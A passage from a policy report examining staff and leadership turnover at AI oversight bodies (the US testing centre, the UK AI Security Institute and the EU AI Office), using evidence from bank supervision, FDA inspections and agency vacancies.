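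A follow-up, *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025), addressed the last of these problems by using ratings from federal executives who worked closely with an agency. Longer vacancies again went with lower ratings, even after the study allowed for differences between Republicans and Democrats. Unhappy staff marking down their own employer are therefore unlikely to explain the whole link, but an agency already in trouble may still be slower to get a leader.

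Their account of how a vacancy does harm is persuasive. The US Office of Personnel Management processes federal retirement claims by hand in an abandoned limestone mine in Pennsylvania, and has had a backlog for years. In January 2021, Kathleen McGettigan, a career official with long experience of the agency, became its acting director. Automating the claims would have taken years and needed the help of hundreds of other agencies. McGettigan was likely to be gone within months, her staff knew that the next director might want something else, and outsiders had little reason to commit money to a plan that might be dropped when she left. It is sensible for an acting head in that position to keep existing programmes running and not take on the hard problem.

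Acting heads also have advantages. Many are career officials who know the agency better than the appointee they stand in for, and Piper and Lewis cite earlier research in which programmes under career managers outperformed comparable ones under political appointees. The legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell concludes that stand-ins generally hurt performance and accountability, but sometimes bring expertise the agency needs and give the president time to find a better nominee. Richardson and colleagues suggest that after enough failed nominations, everyone may begin to treat the acting head as permanent, and the reluctance to start long projects should then fade.

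The case for acting heads depends on having an experienced deputy to promote. But in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021) found from personnel records that senior career officials left at higher rates after presidential elections, particularly from agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. An agency can therefore lose both its political leader and the person best able to stand in within the same few months.

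These surveys compared agencies, whereas the US testing centre is a unit inside one, and its staff are probably less exposed to delays in the Senate. But the centre has also had acting heads, and the point about time horizons applies to any head whom others expect to leave soon. An AI company has little reason to negotiate a difficult agreement on access to its models with someone whose successor may want to reopen it.

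### Signature Bank and its examiners

The closest match for a small AI office comes from bank supervision. Signature Bank of New York failed on 12 March 2023, in what was then the third-largest bank failure in US history. Its main federal supervisor was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Seven weeks after the failure, the agency published FDIC (2023), a review of its supervision of the bank. The agency's chief risk officer had assembled the review team from outside the supervision division.

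The FDIC gave each large bank a dedicated team of examiners. Signature's team had three authorised posts in 2017, five from 2018 to 2021, seven in 2022 and nine in 2023, as the bank grew and took on riskier business. At least one post was vacant 60% of the time, and 17 different people served on the team. Even if every post had always been filled, the team would have provided about 32 person-years of work, an average of less than two years per member during the period. Regional officials thought it took at least six months to get to know a bank of this size.

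The most important post was examiner in charge. The holder's five-year contract ended in late 2021, and the FDIC advertised the job twice without finding a qualified applicant. For most of 2022, a supervisor did it on top of another job. To attract candidates for other posts, the regional office offered temporary appointments that might become permanent, but these generally led to more turnover. Examiners elsewhere in the region were less willing to join the team because they knew about its troubles. Examiners who left the team went to other parts of the FDIC, other regulators and private firms.

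Across the New York office, an average of 40% of the 61 posts for examiners of large banks were vacant or filled temporarily from 2020. Temporary examiners did some of the work, but permanent staff had to spend time teaching them about the bank. When the office planned for 2023, it found that 30% of the hours it needed from dedicated teams at its 13 largest or most complex banks were assigned to posts that were vacant or soon would be.

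The work ran late. A team was supposed to finish a review of one aspect of the bank and discuss it with management within 50 to 60 days, then send a letter within another 45.

| Work on Signature Bank | Expected or typical time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a review and discuss it with the bank | 50 to 60 days | 24 of 36 reviews took 100 days or more |
| Send the letter after that discussion | 45 days | 18 of 36 letters took longer |
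| Whole process, from start to letter | About 105 days | 17 of 36 took 250 days or more, and one took over 400 |
| Annual report for 2020 | 152 days (median for similar banks) | 323 days |
| Annual report for 2021 | 167 days (median for similar banks) | 347 days |

Officials said they had generally cancelled or postponed other reviews because they lacked staff. The quality of the work also suffered, and managers had to rewrite reports. In March 2022 the office brought in experienced examiners to look at how the bank was run, who found serious weaknesses that had probably been there for years. Regional officials thought earlier teams had missed them. A count of finished reviews would not have revealed this failure of technical judgment.

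The handling of that finding also shows that vacancies were not the only problem. The examiners discussed it with the bank in May 2022, but their managers held back the formal letter until they had issued the overdue annual report for 2021. That report, issued in December, described the bank's management as satisfactory. The letter followed in January 2023 and was much more critical. Two of the bank's directors complained that it was harsher than what they had heard about the May meeting. The bank's response was due on 9 March, but it asked for more time and failed on 12 March.

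The FDIC concluded that vacancies and skill gaps in the team had delayed the discovery and reporting of the bank's weaknesses, but not that they caused the failure. The immediate cause was a run on deposits after two other banks, Silvergate and Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed that week. The FDIC attributed the underlying cause to the bank's managers, who had pursued rapid growth funded largely by uninsured deposits without proper controls.

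It is also unclear whether a full team would have changed the outcome. Examiners had known since 2019 that the bank was poor at managing its ability to pay out deposits, and had told it so repeatedly. According to the review, they could have lowered their rating of its management as early as the second half of 2021, so they had enough information to act by then and did not. Seven of the region's 13 large or complex banks had more than a third of their planned examiner hours in empty posts, and a shortage that common can't by itself explain why one bank failed. The review was also the FDIC's own, although it criticized the agency's managers as well as its staffing. A later review for the agency's inspector general, FDIC OIG (2023), made six recommendations for improving supervision, and the FDIC accepted them all.

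The delays and missed weaknesses are still strong evidence because the reviewers could trace them through dated letters and staffing records. They show how a small team of specialists can formally exist for six years without any member learning enough about the company it supervises.

### Drug inspectors at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends investigators to factories worldwide that make medicines for Americans. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly reported that the FDA can't keep enough investigators. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) reports that the vacancy rate in the main pool of about 230 posts rose from 9% in November 2021 to 16% in June 2024.

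Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 investigators into this pool and lost 105. Turnover was 22% in each of the two full years, more than twice the rate in the wider office. A new investigator needs two to three years of experience before inspecting a foreign factory alone, and 36% of the pool still lacked that experience in June 2024. Experienced investigators also did fewer inspections because they were training the others. This matches the earlier arithmetic, in which an office replaces everyone who leaves and still gets less done.

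The FDA carried out 36% fewer drug inspections in the 2023 financial year than in 2019. It attributed the fall partly to having fewer and less experienced investigators. The size of the staffing effect is unknown because the pandemic had halted most inspections between those years and some disruption continued. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had no similar group of inspectors with stable staffing to use as a comparison.

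About 61% of the investigators who left the pool moved to other jobs in the FDA, so their knowledge of drug factories stayed in the agency, but they no longer did inspections. Better pay only partly explained the moves. Of those who went to other FDA centres, at least 29% got a pay rise, which averaged 30%, but at least 42% moved for the same salary. Officials thought the main reason for leaving was travel, which in one investigator's case included 41 hours in transit to reach an inspection in China.

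Less travel would keep more investigators, but it would also mean fewer inspections in the short run, so the FDA has been slow to reduce travel. The FDA wrote to GAO in March 2026 about hiring and ways to reduce the workload, but GAO still listed its recommendation on the problem as open. An AI institute could face a similar choice whenever a new model arrives. It can give its senior evaluators time to train others and document their work, or it can finish the current test sooner.

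When a regulator is short of staff, the delays hold back companies that need approval before they can sell a product, but benefit those whose products are already on sale. GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities* cites a finding by the health department's inspector general that more than 50,000 tobacco products were still on the market in October 2022 while the FDA worked through applications it lacked the staff to process quickly. Most AI oversight resembles the tobacco case, since companies can usually release a model without waiting for government approval.

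In February 2026, GAO's *Overseeing Food and Drug Safety is Getting Harder at FDA* (2026) still used the June 2024 vacancy rate, which predates large cuts. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the FDA, cited health department figures in a July letter to GAO. By those figures, the agency had 4,550 fewer staff in April 2026 than in the 2025 financial year, a drop of almost 22%. According to the letter, the FDA had hired only 350 of the 3,200 extra scientific reviewers and investigators it wanted. These totals cover the whole agency, so they don't give a current vacancy rate for drug investigators.

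### Which results apply to a small technical office

The studies with the strongest causal evidence cover teachers, tax inspectors and social security managers, whose work is least like an AI evaluator's. The evidence is weaker for the cases that most resemble an AI office. The table is ordered from the cases most like an AI office to those least like one.

| Evidence | Why it is relevant to an AI office | Where the comparison is weak |
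|---|---|---|
| Signature Bank examiners (FDIC) | A few specialists had to understand one fast-changing company, and could earn more elsewhere | One case, chosen because the bank failed |
| Drug investigators (GAO) | New staff take years to train, and veterans have to train them | A pool of 230 can cover for a missing colleague |
| Vacant leadership posts (Piper and Lewis; Richardson and colleagues) | Staff and companies wait when they expect a new leader | Based on officials' opinions of whole agencies |
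| Texas and Florida schools (Meier and Hicklin) | Resignations differ from dismissals, and hard tasks from routine ones | Schools can hire from a large supply of trained teachers |
| Brazilian schools (Akhtari and colleagues) | Breaking up a team does harm beyond the loss of individuals | Politicians replaced many people at once |
| Transfers in India, Pakistan and Italy | Officials respond to the reasons for a transfer | Posts are more alike, and output is often easy to count |

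The figures in this evidence, such as changes in test scores, cannot be applied directly to an AI institute. The direction of the effect is more dependable. Unplanned resignations usually make public bodies somewhat worse at their work. Where researchers have found benefits, they came from dismissing weak staff, bringing in better people or giving officials an incentive to perform well.

The effect is modest on average but likely to be larger in an AI office. An institute that loses its only security-cleared chemist can't share out the work the way a school that loses one of 40 teachers can by combining classes for a term. Signature Bank's examiners were similarly hard to replace, and the speed and quality of the team's work clearly suffered.

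The delays would also do more harm at an AI office. The FDIC began reviewing how Signature managed its ability to pay out deposits in November 2021 and sent its letter 262 days later. The bank was still largely the same by then, but an AI company may have replaced the model under test in that time, so the evaluators' findings would describe a system that few people still use.

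## Why has the US testing centre kept losing its leaders?

CAISSI, the US testing centre, lost three directors between February 2025 and July 2026. The government itself has done more to unsettle the centre than the risk of losing specialists to higher-paying companies, which is the usual worry about AI offices. The Trump administration removed one director after four days, changed the office's name twice and ordered it to stop publishing its evaluations. It could do all this without a vote in Congress because the centre has no statute of its own.

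### Probation and a change of mission

Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser in President Biden's White House, became the first director of what was then the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. She left a year later, within weeks of President Trump's return to office. She later joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had signed one of the institute's first testing agreements.

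In the month she left, news reports said that NIST, the institute's parent agency, was preparing to dismiss 497 staff who were still on probation, but it dismissed far fewer. New federal employees usually serve a year's probation, or two years in some posts, during which a manager can dismiss them at short notice and they have few rights of appeal.

Probation makes a young office much easier to cut than an old one. In the earlier example of an office with 100 posts and a quarter of its staff leaving each year, dismissing everyone on a one-year probation would remove about a quarter of the staff. The Commerce Department had announced the AI Safety Institute only 15 months before the threatened dismissals. If an office hired at a steady pace for 15 months and nobody left, 80% of its staff (12 ÷ 15) would be in their first year and could be dismissed in the same way. Those who had already completed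 probation elsewhere in government would be safer, but a new technical office recruits many of its specialists from outside.

The threat of dismissal could also do harm without being carried out. By Gailmard and Patty's argument, an evaluator who spent that spring expecting to be dismissed had little reason to study the office's old correspondence.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's announcement, he said that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre was to be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems, and to look for vulnerabilities in American and foreign systems.

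*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. The testing changed less than the name did. CyberScoop reports that early in Trump's term the centre began working informally with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

### Three heads in four months

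In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published that July, says the White House stepped in to remove him four days later, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that officials asked Burns to resign after realising he had worked at Anthropic. Earlier that year, the government had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for every lawful purpose.

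If the reports are right, Burns was removed because of his former employer, not his ability, and that objection makes the job harder to fill. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so many of the people who know how to test them have worked at one of those companies. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. Hiring regulators from industry raises fair questions about conflicts of interest. A candidate can usually settle those by selling shares or staying out of certain decisions, but neither step would settle an objection to a former employer.

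Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first administration, replaced Burns the same month and resigned on 20 July. Axios' *Scoop* calls his departure abrupt, but a Commerce Department official told the outlet that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the search for a successor had been under way for several weeks. The department gave no further explanation.

The official's account may well be true, but it isn't reassuring. Research on vacant leadership posts suggests that staff and outsiders put off difficult projects when they expect a new head soon. Anyone who knew that Fall was temporary would have had reason to do so from the day he started.

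Fall's temporary replacement was Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University. NIST (2026) had announced Raman's confirmation as its director only two weeks earlier, so he was learning to run the national measurement agency and its AI testing centre at the same time. The Commerce Department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported on 8 November, almost 16 weeks after Fall's resignation, that Raman was still acting head. The department faces no legal deadline, because the time limit on acting officials covers only posts that need Senate confirmation, and the centre's directorship doesn't need it.

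In the meantime the centre changed its name again, and by 12 October 2026 news agencies were calling it CAISSI. NIST's general web page on artificial intelligence, last edited on 30 September 2026, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the president's preferred term.

### Why the centre stopped publishing

The clearest change in the centre's work is that outsiders can no longer read its evaluations. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on 1 May 2026. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the *Journal*'s story, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the order.

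The timing doesn't suggest that the loss of directors caused the halt, since Fall was in charge when the order to halt came and stayed for another six weeks. That order came a week after an executive order on AI security, and officials described the halt as a pause while they put the executive order into effect. They were also increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That worry is a reasonable basis for withholding some results, since a detailed account of how a model found a security flaw could help an attacker, but it is a weaker reason to withhold every report, including those on models that anyone can already download.

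The executive order assigned some work in the centre's field to other bodies. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. According to the *Journal*, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

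The secrecy soon extended beyond the centre. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not release the text, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. So the halt looks like part of a wider policy, and a permanent director might not have been able to prevent it.

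Members of both parties have reason to dislike the policy. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He supports a role for the NSA but asks them to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. He argues that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Wider questions from Congress about the missing reports came in August, according to ABC News.

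The halt in publishing evaluations also affects institutional memory. Published evaluations preserve some of the office's knowledge when staff leave. New employees can read them, and so can testers in London, who may spot mistakes. When the reports stay internal, the office depends more on the people who wrote them. ABC News reports that staff have left the centre, but doesn't say how many.

### Money, influence and the work that continued

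Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, so Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million. ABC News says the British institute's budget is about eight times the centre's, and Transformer says almost six times. If ABC News left out the loan, both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

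The difference may show in what the two institutes find. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' safety documents listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none that the American centre had. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British have done better work. But a team with a third of the staff would probably find less, and the centre may have privately reported problems that the companies did not mention.

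The centre has also had little influence over decisions. During Fall's three months as director, the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested the technology days before the models went offline, and Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials. But according to Transformer, a struggle among advisers and cabinet members with access to the president decided the outcome, and the test results had little effect. Nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the centre, whoever runs it, though a director with years of contacts in Washington might have done better than one who had just arrived.

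| Change at the centre | Most likely main cause | What turnover may have added |
|---|---|---|
| No published evaluations since June 2026 | An order from White House officials | Probably nothing, since Fall was still in post |
| Classified cyber testing given to three other bodies | An executive order | A new director had little time to argue against it |
| Far fewer staff than AISI | A small budget | Departures, in unknown numbers |
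| Little say over Mythos and Fable | No legal authority, and decisions made in the White House | Fall had few established relationships to draw on |

Turnover at the top is therefore a minor cause of what outsiders can see. It is partly a result of the same political direction that stopped the reports, which also led to Burns's removal. The effects of the turnover itself are probably ones that outsiders can't see, such as delayed negotiations with companies.

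Meanwhile, much of the technical work continued. On 5 May, weeks after Burns's removal, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported the centre's testing agreements with three more companies and called them a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section describing the agreements from its website without saying why. The centre's taskforce on national security testing was still adding members in May. During 2026 the centre also worked with AISI on an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was testing models and doing research as it had since the Biden years.

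This continuity makes sense if the evaluators stayed while the directors changed. Christiano was still there in July, and Transformer says many people consider the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. Losing experienced evaluators would disrupt a testing office much more than going without a permanent director for a while, so the next change could matter more than the resignations.

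### Moving closer to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around when Burns left and Fall arrived.

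It is not clear how far the plan has gone. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. That could mean that three people have changed offices, or only that they have new weekly meetings.

Critics fear that the centre will lose its independence, and that the White House could soften or suppress findings on cybersecurity and biological weapons that embarrass the technology industry. They have some grounds for this, since one of the two intended managers helped to order the publication halt. A career scientist who reports to the president's staff may also hesitate to write down an unwelcome conclusion, without anyone outside noticing.

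Supporters of the arrangement think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. The dispute over Mythos and Fable supports this view, because the centre had relevant test results but was too far from where the decisions were made.

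Both sides could be right, because the centre's officials might gain a say in decisions but lose the freedom to tell the public what they found. Early signs favour the critics, since in November the centre was still publishing nothing and its annual allocation was still $10 million.

The arrangement also puts institutional memory at risk. If the three officials move, the government keeps their knowledge, but the evaluators they supervised will have less contact with them. White House offices replace many of their staff when the president changes, so what the three learn there about dealing with AI companies may be lost after January 2029 unless they return to the centre. An informal reporting line makes this worse, because when no document sets out who can approve or stop a test, a later director will struggle to find out who did so and why.

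In October Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead another new body, the Super Intelligence Force, which is to consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations among others, according to the Associated Press (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so it is as easy to redirect or abolish as the centre.

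### What a law would change

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has called for a law that would make the centre a permanent unit of NIST. Its many duties, from testing foreign models to managing agreements with American companies, now rest on decisions that a commerce secretary can reverse, though two proposals would change this.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June 2026, would write the centre and its existing work into law. It would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most a House spending rule allows in such a bill. It also calls for a study of whether the centre needs more powers and whether it should move from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department.

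The Great American AI Act, drafted by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million, more than AISI appears to receive, and take the centre out of NIST. The centre would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Companies building the most advanced models would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. When Transformer described the draft in July, its sponsors had not introduced it and were trying to pass parts of it separately. The draft had lost the support of most Democrats because of a clause overriding state AI laws.

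| | The centre in 2026 | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decisions of the commerce secretary | Its own place in law | Its own place in law |
| Annual funding | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | $20 million | $100 million |
| Location | Inside NIST | Inside NIST, with a study of alternatives | In the Commerce Department, outside NIST |
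| Main work | Voluntary testing and research | The same | Also licensing and overseeing auditors |

Either proposal could make hiring easier, mainly by offering recruits more security. Transformer suggests that a stable legal position might attract more talent. More money would help too, although an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the funds each year. The smaller bill would add $5 million to the centre's 2026 funding, enough for 20 more specialists if each costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads. The bill would also replace a loan that runs out, which is a poor basis for offering permanent jobs.

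The larger proposal would change the kind of knowledge the centre needs to keep, because licensing auditors involves setting precedents. The centre would need lawyers and long-serving case officers as well as evaluators, and it would lose more knowledge each time one of them left.

A statute gives an agency's staff only limited protection, though. Congress created CISA by law in 2018. Since Trump returned to office, the agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and has had no Senate-confirmed leader, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. NIST has had a legal basis for more than a century, but this did not prevent the threat to its 497 probationary staff.

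A law protects an office's existence and duties better than it protects the people in it. With either bill in force, a commerce secretary could not have changed the centre's basic mission just by announcing it. If Congress had added a duty to publish, officials would have needed a legal reason to stop the reports. But the White House could probably still have removed Burns, and Fall could still have resigned after three months. A fixed term for the director would do more to prevent removals, but neither measure would prevent resignations.

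## Can the UK institute and the EU AI Office keep their specialists?

The AI Act sets out the EU AI Office's powers, giving it a legal footing that the American centre lacks. Britain has no equivalent law, yet AISI has recruited specialists faster than the AI Office. Staffing rules explain much of the difference. AISI can hire outside the civil service's normal competitions and add an allowance to its salaries. The AI Office has to use the European Commission's standard procedures, and many of its specialists can stay for no more than six years.

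### AISI's staff and pay

AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to AISI's own *Equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks*. That is about $88 million, which is consistent with the earlier comparisons with the American centre's budget.

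The institute's public descriptions of its work and jobs give no turnover rate, and its headcount isn't enough to calculate one. Technical staff grew by roughly ten in ten months. If a tenth of them leave each year, the institute had to hire about 18 people to grow that much, and if a quarter leave, it had to hire about 30. Both rates are plausible, so the institute could be growing steadily while losing many of its experienced evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* listed no technical posts in November 2026, which could mean that the institute's teams were full or that it had paused hiring.

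AISI staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), first published in the *New York Times*. Technical staff receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", but the institute's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary alone. Someone with a base of £70,000 and an allowance of £50,000 would get a pension contribution of about £20,000, compared with about £35,000 if the whole £120,000 were base salary. Raising take-home pay through the allowance costs the government less than raising base salary, but it does less for a specialist considering a long public career.

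AISI's pay does not come close to what the leading companies offer. Technical workers there can easily earn seven figures, so even someone at the top of AISI's ordinary range gives up at least four-fifths of what a company might pay. Many of the staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages, and some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". People who accept such a large pay cut clearly have other reasons for coming, but the phrase suggests that some never planned to stay.

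AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Its other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Security clearance is harder for newcomers, because the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten. An evaluator who moves from San Francisco for a two-year tour might become eligible for clearance just as the tour ends. The institute can still employ that person in a post that needs no vetting, but the classified work then falls to a smaller group of long-term residents, so losing one of them does more damage.

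### How class approvals work

Civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, which the Civil Service Commission regulates. AISI went to the Commission in 2024 because the specialists it wanted were used to much faster hiring. In their field, a candidate normally goes from application to starting work in a week. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the arrangement that followed, known as "class approvals":

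1. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it.
2. AISI's parent department argued that it had to build the team quickly, and that the rest of government did not have the skills.
3. The Commission approved a class of appointments in advance. It set limits on the type of role and on how AISI could fill it, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews.
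4. AISI chose a small number of people within those limits and reported back regularly.
5. Once the Commission was confident in the process, it raised the number of exceptions the department could use. It has since extended the method to other organisations.

The Commission also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior appointments. This gives outsiders some way to check AISI's hiring for favouritism, which open competition is meant to prevent.

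These exceptions provide specialist skills "for a fixed period". If every appointment lasted two years and everyone served the full term, half the people in these posts would leave each year. With four-year appointments, a quarter would leave. To keep someone longer, AISI would need another exception or an ordinary competition that outsiders could also win. AISI may therefore have to use the slow procedure it avoided when hiring someone, even if it already knows it wants to keep them.

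Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the institute plans. Suppose a fixed-term specialist starts at once, leaves after two years and is replaced immediately, while a permanent specialist takes six months to hire but then stays. As in the earlier staffing example, every new specialist does half as much work in the first year as an experienced colleague.

| Time since the post opened | Work from successive two-year specialists | Work from one permanent specialist |
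|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.5 person-years | 1 person-year |
| Three years | 2 person-years | 2 person-years |
| Four years | 3 person-years | 3 person-years |
| Five years | 3.5 person-years | 4 person-years |

Fast hiring gets more work done at first and falls behind only after four years. It was a reasonable choice for an institute that started in late 2023 with urgent work and few staff, but it looks less attractive as the institute gets older. The table also counts only work and leaves out memory. After five years, the permanent specialist remembers every test after the first six months, while the third two-year specialist remembers only the latest year.

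Fixed-term contracts also weaken job security, which Gailmard and Patty considered necessary for expertise. Someone who always meant to leave after two years would learn no more on a permanent contract, so fixed terms do the most harm to expertise among people who would have liked to stay.

### AISI's leaders in 2026

In June 2026 AISI's website listed five leaders: a chair, an interim director, a chief technology officer, a chief scientist and a research director. By the end of November, three had given up those posts.

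Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, joined from Google DeepMind in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls it his favourite job so far and says he is leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit to research alignment (how to make AI systems behave as people intend). He also thinks friction with the rest of government has fallen because the institute's good results earned it more freedom. He wrote the piece partly to recruit a successor, so it isn't a neutral account of working there, but it is more specific than most farewell notes, particularly about how the job changed.

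At first, Irving spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and the other 20% on topics ranging from the statistics of evaluations to how fast AI might advance. By the end he had reversed the proportions and was dividing most of his time across nearly all of AISI's research teams. Another expert can take over a single research project from its files, but knowledge of how a dozen projects relate to one another is harder to hand over because no team has a reason to write it down.

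Irving also knew the reasons behind some early decisions. In his first days at AISI, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in 2024. If a company later disputes what a phrase means, knowing which alternatives the drafters rejected will help. Irving planned to remain an adviser, so his former colleagues should still be able to ask him.

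Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, also kept a connection to AISI. She gave up that job and her other full-time role, as the prime minister's AI adviser, at the end of September because of personal circumstances. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would become AISI's vice-chair and an adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Neither she nor Irving left for an AI company, so better pay might not have kept them. AISI's flexible hiring rules could only help to replace them.

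The director changed as well. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director until at least June. Henry de Zoete held the post by 7 September, when the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee wrote to him to complain. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) said that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for a reply, which then offered a date when MPs would be away. The change of director may have caused the delay, but so may the summer holidays. AISI had two directors by late November, according to *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which both signed with that title.

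Meanwhile the government reorganised AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By September the minister for AI was working across the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the address on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). At the end of November, AISI's website still named the old department.

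Class approvals show how this reorganisation could cause the kind of forgetting Pollitt described. The Civil Service Commission expanded them because it had come to trust particular people at AISI and the old department, who met it regularly and reported on each use. If those people have moved, someone in the new department has to learn why the limits exist before asking to change them.

So far, AISI doesn't seem to have lost influence as a result of the changes. On 30 November, two months after Leung stopped being his adviser, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read a committee of MPs parts of the directors' letter, which warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He called the institute "a global asset", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The American centre had nothing like this access when the administration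 was deciding what to do about Mythos and Fable.

The speed and quality of an institute's work on new models would be a better test of its technical strength than its influence, since a prime minister may keep trusting an institute for some time after its best evaluators have left. In April 2026, AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. If the next comparable evaluation takes much longer or finds less, the loss of senior staff would be one likely reason.

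### How many people enforce the AI Act

The AI Office has also grown quickly. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) reports that it had about 85 staff in December 2024, only about 30 of whom were implementing the AI Act. By autumn 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 before the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. But in 2026 the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that it had "more than 140". The Office probably missed its target, because it hired too few people or because some existing staff left.

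More than 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff members, or nearly 30%, worked in its AI safety unit, and most of them had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. The lower figure could reflect a few departures or a different way of counting. The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 staff when enforcement began in August, according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis, 2026). The Office's other units do different work, such as supporting European research in AI and robotics.

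*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. But the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications by 8 September for about 40 contract posts, which the Commission expected to fill during 2027 if the budget allowed. The two sources probably describe the same posts. If so, none of the new staff were at work when the Office's powers took effect.

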